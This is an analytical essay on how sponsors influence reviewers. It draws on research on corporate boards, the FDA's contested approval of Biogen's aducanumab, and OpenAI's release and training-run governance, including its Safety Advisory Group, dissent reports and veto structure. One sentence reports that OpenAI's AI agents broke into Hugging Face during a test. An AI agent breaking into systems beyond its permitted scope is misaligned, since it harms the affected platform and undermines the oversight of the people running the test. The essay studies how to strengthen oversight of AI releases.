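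Compulsory publication also gives boards a reason to settle disagreements privately, as Greenspan predicted for the Fed. Khanna and Ma expect Chinese boards to work harder than others at resolving conflicts with independent directors before a vote, so the published dissents probably understate how often directors object. Those dissents can also be hard to interpret. Ma and Khanna report in their working paper that dissenting directors tended to give mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly. An executive who reads that a reviewer had "some reservations" about an AI model should probably ask the reviewer what those reservations were.

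### Charm as a substitute for control

*Board games* (Westphal, 1998) examined how chief executives respond when changes in a board's structure make it more independent, using company records and a survey of chief executives and outside directors at 221 large and medium-sized US companies. Chief executives facing such changes did more to win directors over, both by persuasion and by ingratiation, such as flattery and favours. These efforts offset the effect that greater independence would otherwise have had on corporate strategy and the chief executive's pay.

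This is the most direct evidence that formal independence can increase private lobbying, but it shows only an association and dates from the 1990s. Companies may add independent directors because shareholders are already unhappy, and a chief executive under pressure has good reason to charm directors whatever the board's makeup. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn in a survey of board research that a board's membership and its actions are hard to study separately because the same circumstances influence both.

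Companies can also choose independent directors who are already friends of management. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that followed accounting scandals, increased the demand for outside monitoring. Wintoki and Xi (2019) found in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* that companies responded by replacing insiders with outside directors who had social ties to management. These appointments satisfied the rule, but a friend of the chief executive may find it nearly as hard to say no as an employee would.

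Directors have career reasons to be agreeable too. Kellogg Insight (2008) describes research by James Westphal and a colleague named Stern, which found that challenging the chief executive on strategy one time fewer, paying two more compliments and doing one personal favour over twelve months made a person 64% more likely to join another board where that chief executive was a director. Emerald Publishing's account of a survey of 760 directors reports that people who liked monitoring and control were very unlikely to become prominent among those who sit on several boards.

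These American findings seem to contradict the Chinese findings that dissenters gained seats. The difference may arise because a Chinese director's dissent is published, so every company that might want a tough monitor can see it. An American director's objection is known mainly to the people in the room, including the chief executive, who may or may not recommend the director later. This is only a guess, since the two countries differ in many other ways. If it is right, reviewers whose objections stay inside an AI company can become known there as difficult, while nobody outside learns that they are careful.

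### Doubts that everyone shares and nobody voices

Directors may stay silent even when no one has lobbied them. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors at medium-sized US companies. When a company was performing poorly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about its strategy, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. They were then less likely to mention those worries in the meeting, and the board was less likely to change course.

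A board can unanimously approve a plan that every member doubts. Suppose each of its five members would speak up if she knew that two others agreed with her. Each sees that the other four look calm, so she says nothing, and her silence makes her look calm to them. The plan passes even though nobody has changed her mind or given in to an argument.

Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates the problem with a small public-health group in Denver that wanted to legalize needle exchange. After the city council refused, one forceful board member proposed running an exchange illegally. For months the others attended meetings about how to do it, although they were uneasy about breaking the law. Mary Seawell, the vice president, thought she was the only one with doubts. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed. The group never recovered from the quarrel that followed with the member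 who had made the proposal.

Someone who canvasses can deliberately create the same misunderstanding. When the release lead told the fourth reviewer that three colleagues were comfortable, she gave him a reason to think his doubts were unusual. One of the three had agreed only in exchange for a condition, but the fourth reviewer had no way of knowing that unless he asked her.

He could have found out by telephoning her, so this is a good argument for private contact among reviewers without the sponsor present. Westphal and Bednar's results offer some indirect support. Directors misjudged their colleagues less on boards where more of them were friends and where they had similar backgrounds. Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist who studies the same bias, found this thought-provoking because people usually think directors stay silent when boards are too close-knit. He and the researchers agree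 that social ties can either encourage doubts or suppress them, and nobody has yet worked out when each happens. Choosing similar people as reviewers because of this finding would be unwise, since they are also likely to miss the same things.

Talk among reviewers has a drawback. In experiments, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who know which way their colleagues lean are worse at processing new evidence. Reviewers could avoid most of this problem by reading the file first and then sharing doubts instead of votes. A reviewer who says "I don't understand why the refusal rate dropped in the second run" points a colleague to the issue without suggesting how to vote.

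Westphal suggests ways to get directors to raise doubts without relying on friendship. Directors could write down the pros and cons of a strategy anonymously for the group's leader to read aloud, or the board could appoint devil's advocates. He also thinks people are less likely to stay silent about doubts they share once they know about this tendency. The anonymous list looks most useful for a risk review, because it can reveal a shared doubt without anyone having to be the first to admit it. It won't help much if only one person on the committee understands a particular risk, because everyone will know who wrote that line.

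### What a friendly board gets told

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that shareholders can do better with a board that is friendlier to management, because boards advise as well as monitor. A chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice, but she also gives them more grounds for interfering. An independent board monitors harder, so she has more reason to withhold information from it.

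As a made-up example, suppose a chief executive knows that a project has a serious fault. If she tells the board, she gains 2 from its advice but loses 5 if it stops the project. She will tell directors only if the chance that they stop it is below 2/5, or 40%. After learning of the fault, a friendly board would stop the project 30% of the time and a tough board 60% of the time, but neither can stop it over a fault it hasn't heard about.

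| Board | Would stop the project if told | Does she tell them? | Chance the project stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very friendly | 5% | Yes | 5% |
| Friendly | 30% | Yes | 30% |
| Tough | 60% | No | 0% |
| Tough, with its own access to the facts | 60% | It makes no difference | 60% |

In this example the friendly board is the better check on management, because it is the only one of the first three that both hears of the fault and often acts on it. The ideal, though, is the toughest board that the chief executive would still confide in, which here would stop the project just under 40% of the time.

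The last row shows the argument's main limit, which is that it depends on the chief executive being able to withhold what she knows. If directors can get the facts without her, they gain nothing by being soft on her. The Israeli chief executive who stopped reporting his figures fits the theory, since he couldn't appoint the board and had bad news it might act on, but the board still removed him.

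According to a Hoover Institution study, directors actively seek outside advice, using paid advisers mainly in their early years on boards and unpaid ones for broad questions of strategy and culture. Such advisers can improve a director's judgement, but they are unlikely to know about a fault the company has not disclosed. Finding such a fault requires access to the company's own records. An AI developer can arrange this more easily than most companies, because test logs are files that its systems could send to reviewers automatically, including results the release lead would prefer to leave out.

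Some information will never be in a log, such as an engineer's suspicion that a test is too easy. The theory does give a reason to keep relations friendly when reviewers need such information, or else to separate advice from judgement. Adams and Ferreira also compare companies that have one board with companies that have two. If advisers can't stop a project, and don't pass on what they hear to those who can, a sponsor loses nothing by being frank with them. Ethics boards' non-voting staff offer scientists something like this. However, the reviewers who vote may never learn what the advisers know.

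Directors must also decide how much to tell each other, and pressure to conform may lead them to share more if explaining is easy enough. A director who hates being the only vote against a proposal can keep quiet and vote with the rest, or she can persuade colleagues before the vote, which requires her to explain what she knows. A secret ballot would remove her fear of standing alone, and with it that reason to talk. Silence is more likely if explaining takes a week of work and nobody has time to listen. Westphal and Bednar's survey suggests that directors often stay silent when a company is doing badly.

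### Sessions without management

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to hold regular meetings of their outside directors without management, known as executive sessions. Directors can use them to say what they would not say in front of the chief executive and to find out whether others share their concerns. Holding the sessions regularly matters because requesting a special one would signal distrust.

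Many boards, especially those chaired by the chief executive, also have a lead independent director, who runs these sessions and speaks for the outside directors. *Unpacking board culture* (2021), a guide to the psychology of boards, warns that without one, directors may defer too much to a chief executive who chairs the board.

Little evidence shows how much these sessions change. The American rules arrived with other reforms of the early 2000s, so it is hard to separate their effects, and the sessions leave few detailed records. Even with these sessions, 43% of directors of US public companies said it was difficult to express a dissenting view, according to a survey reported in FM magazine's *What to do if your board is too friendly* (2019). Lorsch and MacIver had reported in 1989, before the reforms, that 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand. The two surveys measured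 slightly different things, so the small difference is weak evidence that the sessions helped. In *How silence shapes board decisions*, Kakabadse and Kakabadse (2025) describe directors who still hesitate to raise concerns because the personal and professional risks feel high, and attribute this more to board culture than to a lack of individual courage. If they are right, meeting without the chief executive will help only where colleagues welcome an objection.

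The best support for such sessions in the evidence on boards comes from an informal example. The Israeli directors who lost faith in their chief executive had to find out that they agreed before they could act. They could hardly have done so openly in their ordinary meetings, because chief executives almost always attended. It still took them many months, and a regular session might have brought them to the same conclusion sooner.

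Private sessions can also leave problems unresolved. *Unpacking board culture* reports that some directors save their concerns for the executive session and rely on the lead director to pass them on. If the lead director doesn't, the directors feel that they have spoken up, but the chief executive doesn't know that anyone objected. A risk committee that met without the release lead could fail in the same way. If three reviewers told each other that they distrusted the pathogen test, but nobody asked the release lead to make it harder, the model would be no safer.

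## The US drug regulator and Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Its own doctors and statisticians examine the trial data, so it depends less on the sponsor's account than most company directors do. In June 2021 it approved aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although a panel of outside experts had rejected the evidence. Some of the FDA staff who favoured approval had spent a year working on that evidence with Biogen. This suggests that reviewers can get too close to a proposal even when they have full access to the facts.

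Most of the record comes from two investigations. Congressional staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen for *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022). The health department's inspector general compared aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm) with 23 other drugs in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025).

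The FDA approves drugs by two main routes. For traditional approval, the company must show that the drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. For accelerated approval, meant for serious diseases, the company need only show that the drug affects a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit, but it must confirm the benefit afterwards. In difficult cases the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose votes don't bind it.

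### From stopped trials to a joint working group

Aducanumab removes amyloid plaque, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302, to test whether the drug also slowed mental decline. The company stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee judged from interim results that the trials were unlikely to succeed. When more results arrived after that decision, the drug appeared to slow decline in Study 302 but not in Study 301.

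Two months later, Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, shared findings with Billy Dunn, director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which seems the right response to a private approach. At that meeting, on 14 June, the two sides agreed to analyse the data together, and in July they decided to meet several times a week.

The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year, though nobody knows the true total. They found no official record of 66 of these beyond emails arranging the conversation. According to one FDA reviewer, Biogen, the drug's sponsor, kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

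The inspector general found only 13 meetings in the FDA's official file on aducanumab, five of them from that year. Other drugs also had poor records. About a quarter of the 152 meetings identified for all 24 drugs had neither minutes nor a summary.

### Where advice became joint authorship

Much of this contact was legitimate. The FDA encourages companies to seek its advice while they develop a drug, and it expects to give more advice when the disease is serious. Ethics boards similarly advise scientists before they submit a study.

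In the working group, FDA staff went further and helped produce the analysis they would later have to judge. The FDA later defended this partly by saying that Dunn had thought Study 302 might be "a home run". The House committees object that the agency agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analysis needed to understand the results. Reviewers who spend months trying to explain why one trial failed will probably find it harder to conclude that there is no good explanation.

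In autumn 2020, as the FDA prepared to consult its advisory committee, it wrote a joint briefing document with Biogen. Normally the agency and the company each write their own, so the outside experts can compare two accounts. The FDA had written joint documents only nine times before, always for cancer drugs.

Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments, which went further than the checks for factual errors that AI developers make on some outside assessors' reports. On 9 October FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph the staff had drafted for the agency's response into the company's section, and Biogen did. A panel member who noticed that the company's argument and the agency's assessment agreed would have counted them as two opinions, although FDA staff had written part of both.

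A reviewer at an AI developer could, with good intentions, become a co-author of the safety case she is reviewing in the same way. Her job includes telling the release lead that the safety case doesn't address a failed test, but not drafting the passage that explains why the failure doesn't matter.

### What happened to the statisticians' dissent

FDA statisticians belonged to the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer told colleagues that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Around October, after the statisticians had raised concerns, the rest of the group stopped inviting them to meetings.

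The statisticians learned of the joint briefing document only when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due. Their colleagues and Biogen had by then been writing it for at least a month. In October 2020, Dunn's office decided that it could not resolve the disagreement without postponing the panel. Dunn reported meeting the statisticians' leaders to discuss the disagreement shortly before the deadline, but the director of their division did not recall any such meeting.

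The FDA reviewed its own conduct in early 2021, after the consumer group Public Citizen complained. The review concluded that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects", but that contact before Biogen applied had been appropriate. Its criticism of the briefing document was stronger. The document had given the statisticians' view less weight and leaned towards approval, and the review concluded that staff should not have used a joint document when they disagreed among themselves. The FDA's cancer office, which had invented joint briefing documents, said it would have hesitated to use one in those circumstances.

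The statisticians could have started a formal dispute, which can go all the way to the FDA's commissioner, but their objections stayed informal. A formal dispute might not have helped them, because an earlier one over eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, had ended with the commissioner upholding approval.

But the dissent did reach the outside panel. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the statistician Tristan Massie telling the panel that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing". He called for another trial.

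### The outside panel's votes

The panel met on 6 November 2020. Its 11 voting members had not taken part in the year of joint work, and they answered four questions:

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, an earlier and smaller trial, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
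| Has Biogen shown strong evidence of an effect on the physical signs of the disease, such as plaque? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The FDA had chosen these questions, and in the first it asked members to set aside the trial that had failed. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) reported that the members objected to the drug and also criticised the agency for bias in how it presented the analyses.

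The panel rejected the case for the drug even after reading a document that favoured it, which is good evidence that the joint work had affected somebody's judgement. The inspector general connects the last vote to the statistician's unanswered criticisms. The statistician had failed to persuade the working group, but he persuaded people who had not helped to write the opposing case.

This was not a controlled experiment, however, and the outside experts may simply have wanted stronger proof than the FDA's staff did. Staff who favoured approval also disagreed about which type to grant. The neuroscience office's clinical lead and the clinical pharmacology office wanted traditional approval, while Dunn came to support accelerated approval.

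### Approval on grounds the panel never judged

For nine months the FDA seriously considered only traditional approval. On 7 April 2021 an internal council of its experts responded unfavourably to that plan. Less than three weeks later, senior officials met to consider accelerated approval instead, on the grounds that aducanumab reduces plaque. The heads of the FDA's drug, biologics and cancer centres supported this. The director of biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence was too weak for any type of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

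Neither the panel nor the internal council had considered whether removing plaque was likely to help patients. The panel had voted only on whether the drug affected plaque, and Dunn had told members that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". In its 2018 guidance, the FDA had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using plaque that way. The agency thus overrode the panel on the question it had put to them, then approved the drug on different grounds without consulting the panel again.

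Dunn wrote to the panel's chair that day to thank members for their "candid discussion and feedback" (*Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn, 2021). Three members resigned, and one of them called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

A decision-maker should be able to overrule advisers, who don't bear responsibility for the result and can be wrong. An AI company's chief executive may also learn something after an outside panel has voted. But if the company changes its grounds for releasing a model, it could send the new argument to the panel, which would take a few days or weeks. Otherwise a sponsor who loses on one argument can switch to another that no independent reviewer has examined.

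Overriding advisers can also lower the standard for later decisions. After approving eteplirsen, the FDA considered similar drugs with similar effects on the same marker. One reviewer doubted that one drug's effect met the legal standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. A release lead could likewise cite the exception made for the last model when she asks for another.

### The case for approving it

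The FDA's strongest defence is that patients had no treatment that changed the course of the disease. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and many of them would have declined past the stage where the drug might help during the years another large trial would have taken. Accelerated approval would let patients take the drug while Biogen ran that trial. The agency believed this need also justified working so closely with the company.

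Patients made this case themselves at the November meeting. Alzheimer's Research UK, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, recalled them describing what the disease had done to them and their families. The charity wanted new treatments "made available without delay". Someone in the early stages of a fatal disease might reasonably take a drug with, say, a 30% chance of working, even if a healthy statistician would want more proof.

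The officials who approved the drug also had scientific reasons. In Study 302, patients whose plaque fell more seemed to do better, and results from similar drugs suggested the same. Some of those results came out only after the panel had met. According to Good Morning America, the FDA told ABC News that it had based its decision on "our scientific evaluation of the data".

These are serious arguments for accepting weaker evidence. But patients who are willing to take a risk still need an honest account of how large it is, so the arguments don't justify leaving statisticians out of meetings or denying the panel separate briefing documents.

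Later events partly supported the FDA's view that removing plaque would probably help patients, though they don't show that aducanumab works. In 2023 the FDA gave traditional approval to lecanemab, another plaque-removing drug, after a further trial confirmed that it helped patients. The agency approved a third, donanemab, in 2024.

Biogen launched aducanumab at $56,000 a year, but several hospitals and insurers declined to use or cover it, and it earned only $3 million in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which could have shown whether the panel was right. The company cited other priorities and denied any safety or efficacy concerns, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological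 Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*.

### What the FDA changed

The FDA's internal review recommended that the agency use joint briefing documents only when the whole agency agrees about the data, tell senior managers about disputes before a panel meets, and record contact that takes place outside formal meetings. In late 2022 Congress also required the agency to set up a council of senior officials to oversee accelerated approvals.

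The inspector general also asked the FDA to keep better records of its meetings with companies and to list the circumstances in which the new council must advise on a drug. The FDA accepted the first request and rejected the second. In May 2026 the inspector general closed the first as implemented and the second as unimplemented. Investigators should now find it easier to learn who met whom, but the council still isn't required to advise on a disputed drug.

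### Advisory panels in 2025 and 2026

The FDA was consulting outside panels less often before it approved aducanumab. Panels considered 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied the panels, found that the FDA approved a drug over a panel's objection about once a year in that period, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. An agency can avoid such conflicts by not consulting a panel.

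In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop convening panels on individual drugs. He considered the panels redundant and a burden on companies and the agency, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The FDA held 14 advisory meetings of all kinds that year, down from 38 in 2024, according to the National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Richard Pazdur, who had backed aducanumab's accelerated approval as head of the cancer centre, argued after leaving the FDA that it needed public meetings "especially when there is this potential for political influence", according to the same article.

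The FDA's panels resumed in spring 2026 after a nine-month gap, and by July one was again voting on individual treatments. In September the agency began recruiting members nationwide and called the committees a "cornerstone" of its process (FDA, 2026). That policy may not last, because the agency changed its acting commissioner again in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

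Whoever picks a panel's members can also influence its decision before it meets. In July 2026 one panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favours. Fidler (2026) noted in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that there was little evidence of their benefits or safety. The panel included people who promoted such products, as Perrone (2026) had reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. Its members could have made up their minds before the meeting even without any private conversation with a sponsor.

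Less visible ties are common too. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a University of Southern California study of nearly 240 panel meetings from 2013 to 2022. At nearly 40% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative had ties to an advocacy group that drugmakers funded. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review, often without public disclosure. Such ties don't guarantee a favorable vote. At 89% of meetings on nervous-system drugs, such as aducanumab, a consumer representative was linked to a drugmaker-funded group, yet the 2020 panel gave Biogen only six yes votes out of 44.

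## Release decisions inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The public learned of the FDA's dealings with Biogen because Congress could demand the records. Outsiders know far less about how AI developers decide whether to release a model. Their sources are the procedures that companies publish, the accounts of former employees and journalists, and a few decisions whose outcome became public. The procedures show who must see the evidence and who makes the decision, but they include very little about who may talk to whom beforehand.

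METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks from their most capable models. OpenAI's documents are the most useful on reviewer independence because they state who appoints the internal reviewers and who can overrule them.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a proposal to release a powerful new model passes through these steps:

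| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities report | OpenAI staff | Set out the test results and anything that affects how to read them |
| Capability review | Safety Advisory Group | Find that the model has or has not crossed a risk threshold, or ask for deeper tests |
| Safeguards report | OpenAI staff | List the ways severe harm could happen, the evidence for each safeguard and the risk that remains |
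| Safeguards review | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or other conditions |
| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Ask for reports and review the decision, which the board can reverse |

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It can ask for any further test, including work by outside experts, and seek an independent opinion on what staff have given it. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, the sponsor gains by withholding the report from some reviewers, but a release lead at OpenAI who followed the framework could not withhold it from this group.

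The group has much less power over the decision. Leadership can act without its participation, and OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". A fair argument for this is that advisers who won't be accountable for a decision shouldn't be able to block it by never finishing their work. But it also gives a sponsor who expects the group to object a reason to go to the chief executive first.

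Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, which favours conditions over refusals. Conditions are often better, as when the invented company's security reviewer got the monitoring extended. But people also agree to conditions when they want to end an argument, as with the month off the internet.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, adds a safeguard against weak bargains by requiring OpenAI to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If the invented company had done this, its third reviewer could have asked what was supposed to change after a month to make the model safe on live websites.

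Neither framework requires a record of what each adviser thought. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The summary would show what the group recommended, but might not show whether every member had read the reports or only one had and the others had agreed.

### Who chooses the advisers

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve for one year, and the chief executive or designee may reappoint them. The chair's post is meant to rotate, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs.

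So the person who receives the advice also decides each year who will give it. The company says reappointment keeps experience in the group, while short terms bring in new people. But hoping for reappointment can make people less willing to speak up, as it seems to have done on Chinese boards. A single term of two or three years would give OpenAI's advisers some experience without that pressure.

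The chair's power also affects canvassing. On a committee that needs five votes, a release lead has to win over five people or start a persuasion cascade. If the chair can settle the group's position, one conversation may be enough. The chair may ask hard questions in that conversation and get the logs, but the other members' knowledge then counts only if the chair hears it and is willing to use it.

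Neither framework has a rule on contact with the advisers before a decision. Under both, a sponsor can speak to advisers one at a time and tell one what another thinks, and nobody has to log the conversation. The frameworks would have allowed everything the invented release lead did in her week. OpenAI may have stricter internal rules that it hasn't published. The advisers are senior people at the sponsor's company, so they probably meet the sponsor often on other business, and a ban on contact would be unworkable.

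The board is further from the sponsor, but it gets much of its information from management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that company leadership would brief the Safety and Security Committee on the tests for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. This contact could be very important if management stopped reporting bad results, as one Israeli chief executive did, but less so if a senior manager sat in on every conversation. OpenAI has not said whether one does.

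Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the advisory group's recommendations went to both the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Under the 2025 version, they go to leadership, and the board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports. Directors may therefore have to ask to find out whether the chief executive rejected any advice.

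Formal powers are also a poor guide to influence. Aleksander Mądry led the team that tested for severe risks until OpenAI moved him to other work. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes an unnamed former senior employee who recalled a time when Mądry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one person's opinion, but a chart of committees would not show such a difference in influence.

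### Earlier disputes over who had approved what

Before the Safety Advisory Group existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Three reported disputes concern whether the board had given that approval.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Microsoft of testing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some of the tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

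The other two come from Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director at the time, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Later, Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo, a faster successor, didn't need the joint board's review. When Murati checked with the top lawyer, he told her he hadn't said that.

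OpenAI gave its most formal reply to the wider complaints about Altman in March 2024, before Hagey's account appeared. It announced that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the previous board's decision to dismiss him and concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers concluded about the disputed approvals.

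If Hagey's account is right, in both cases it was enough to say that reviewers elsewhere had approved or did not need to, without persuading any reviewer. This resembles the experiments in which made-up preferences changed how people read the evidence, except that here people may not have looked at the evidence at all. Toner and Murati each found the problem by checking with the person or record that the claim was about, which took one question.

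The 2025 framework addresses the kind of dispute that arose over GPT-4 Turbo by giving the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether a model needs review. A sponsor can still fail to tell the group that a model exists, but can no longer settle the question by citing a lawyer.

A launch date can also decide the outcome of a review in advance. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a planned May launch, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts could be true, since a team can run every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate an unexpected result. Reviewers in that position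 know what everyone expects of them, even if nobody approaches them privately beforehand.

### Three leaders with a veto

Some outsiders thought OpenAI's first framework gave too few people the power to stop a release. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposed requiring four separate groups to approve any potentially risky deployment. It cited the space shuttle Challenger, which launched in 1986 against the advice of engineers who had no veto.

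In 2026 OpenAI moved towards vetoes over training, but not over release. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because a new model, Astra, had come close to the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Under the 2025 text, a model that reaches this threshold needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

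*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how safety cases are prepared and judged under OpenAI's September guidelines. Before a frontier training run starts or continues, the team prepares a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

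Caillaud and Tirole's model suggests that whether three vetoes are safer than one depends on how hard the safety case is to read. Suppose, as before, that each leader gains 1 from a good approval and loses 4 from a bad one. The head of research starts out 90% sure that he would gain from the run, the chief scientist 75% and the head of safety 62%, and any run that satisfies the head of safety would also satisfy the other two. All three have a copy of the safety case.

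| Cost of reading the safety case | Head of safety decides alone | All three hold a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reads it and approves 62% of the time | Only the head of safety reads it, and the run passes 62% of the time |
| 0.7 | Refuses without reading it | Only the chief scientist reads it, and the run passes 75% of the time |

In the top row, reading takes so little effort that the head of safety reads the case himself, whatever his colleagues do. The other two can safely follow him, so the extra vetoes change nothing. In the bottom row, reading the case would take the head of safety too much effort to be worthwhile if he were alone, and he is too doubtful to approve it unread. With three vetoes, the chief scientist finds the case just worth reading, and her approval raises his confidence from 62% to about 83%. Reading the case himself would now reduce his expected loss by about 0.69,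 slightly less than the effort of reading it (0.7), so he approves it unread, as does the head of research. In 13 runs out of 100, the three leaders approve something that the head of safety would have vetoed if he had read the case.

The numbers are invented, and the bottom row is a narrow case. If the head of safety set the loss from a bad run at 10 instead of 4, he would need to be 91% sure before approving unread, and the chief scientist's approval wouldn't make him that sure. Anyone who believes a failed run could cause what OpenAI means by severe harm, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, should read the file however long it is. But a leader weighs the loss he personally expects to feel, and he may not expect to feel much of it if two colleagues he trusts have already approved.

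The dissent report is probably the more valuable of the two changes. It gives leaders a source of information other than the sponsor, which Caillaud and Tirole's model leaves out. It also saves them reading time, because they can go straight to the disputed points. The experiments on devil's advocates give it some support, though the critics in them had no manager to please. If the report's writer discusses each objection with the training team before the leaders see it, the report could end up much milder than the first draft, as happened with some of the FDA's responses to Biogen.

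Vetoes also affect who gets the job. A chief executive will be more careful about appointing someone who can stop a training run than someone who can only object, and may prefer a person known to be reasonable. A critic who notices faults but has no veto could be more useful than an agreeable colleague with one. One of OpenAI's three veto-holders is also the head of research or a vice president, who is likely to be responsible for the run or close to the person who is. That veto probably adds little independence, although it does prevent research leaders from saying later that they never approved the run.

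The guidelines are meant to make careless approval riskier for the person who gives it. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and safety counts in performance reviews. The board's committee can see the file, and auditors are to get enough access to check whether its claims are true. The guidelines would work better if performance reviews also rewarded people who had objected, even when their objections turned out to be mistaken.

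### A review at every stage

OpenAI's November account of its safeguards extends the idea of separate decisions to a model's whole life cycle. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it is released to the public. The second review can draw on evidence that did not exist at the first, because several weeks of staff use may reveal faults that tests were not designed to find.

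Each approval also adds pressure to grant the next. By the time a model reaches its last review, leaders have approved its training and staff have come to depend on it. A reviewer who objects then seems to be criticising everyone who approved it earlier. One FDA reviewer felt bound by past approvals of similar drugs, and it would be even harder to refuse a model that had itself been approved at an earlier stage. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by having different people judge different stages, but it hasn't disclosed whether it does.

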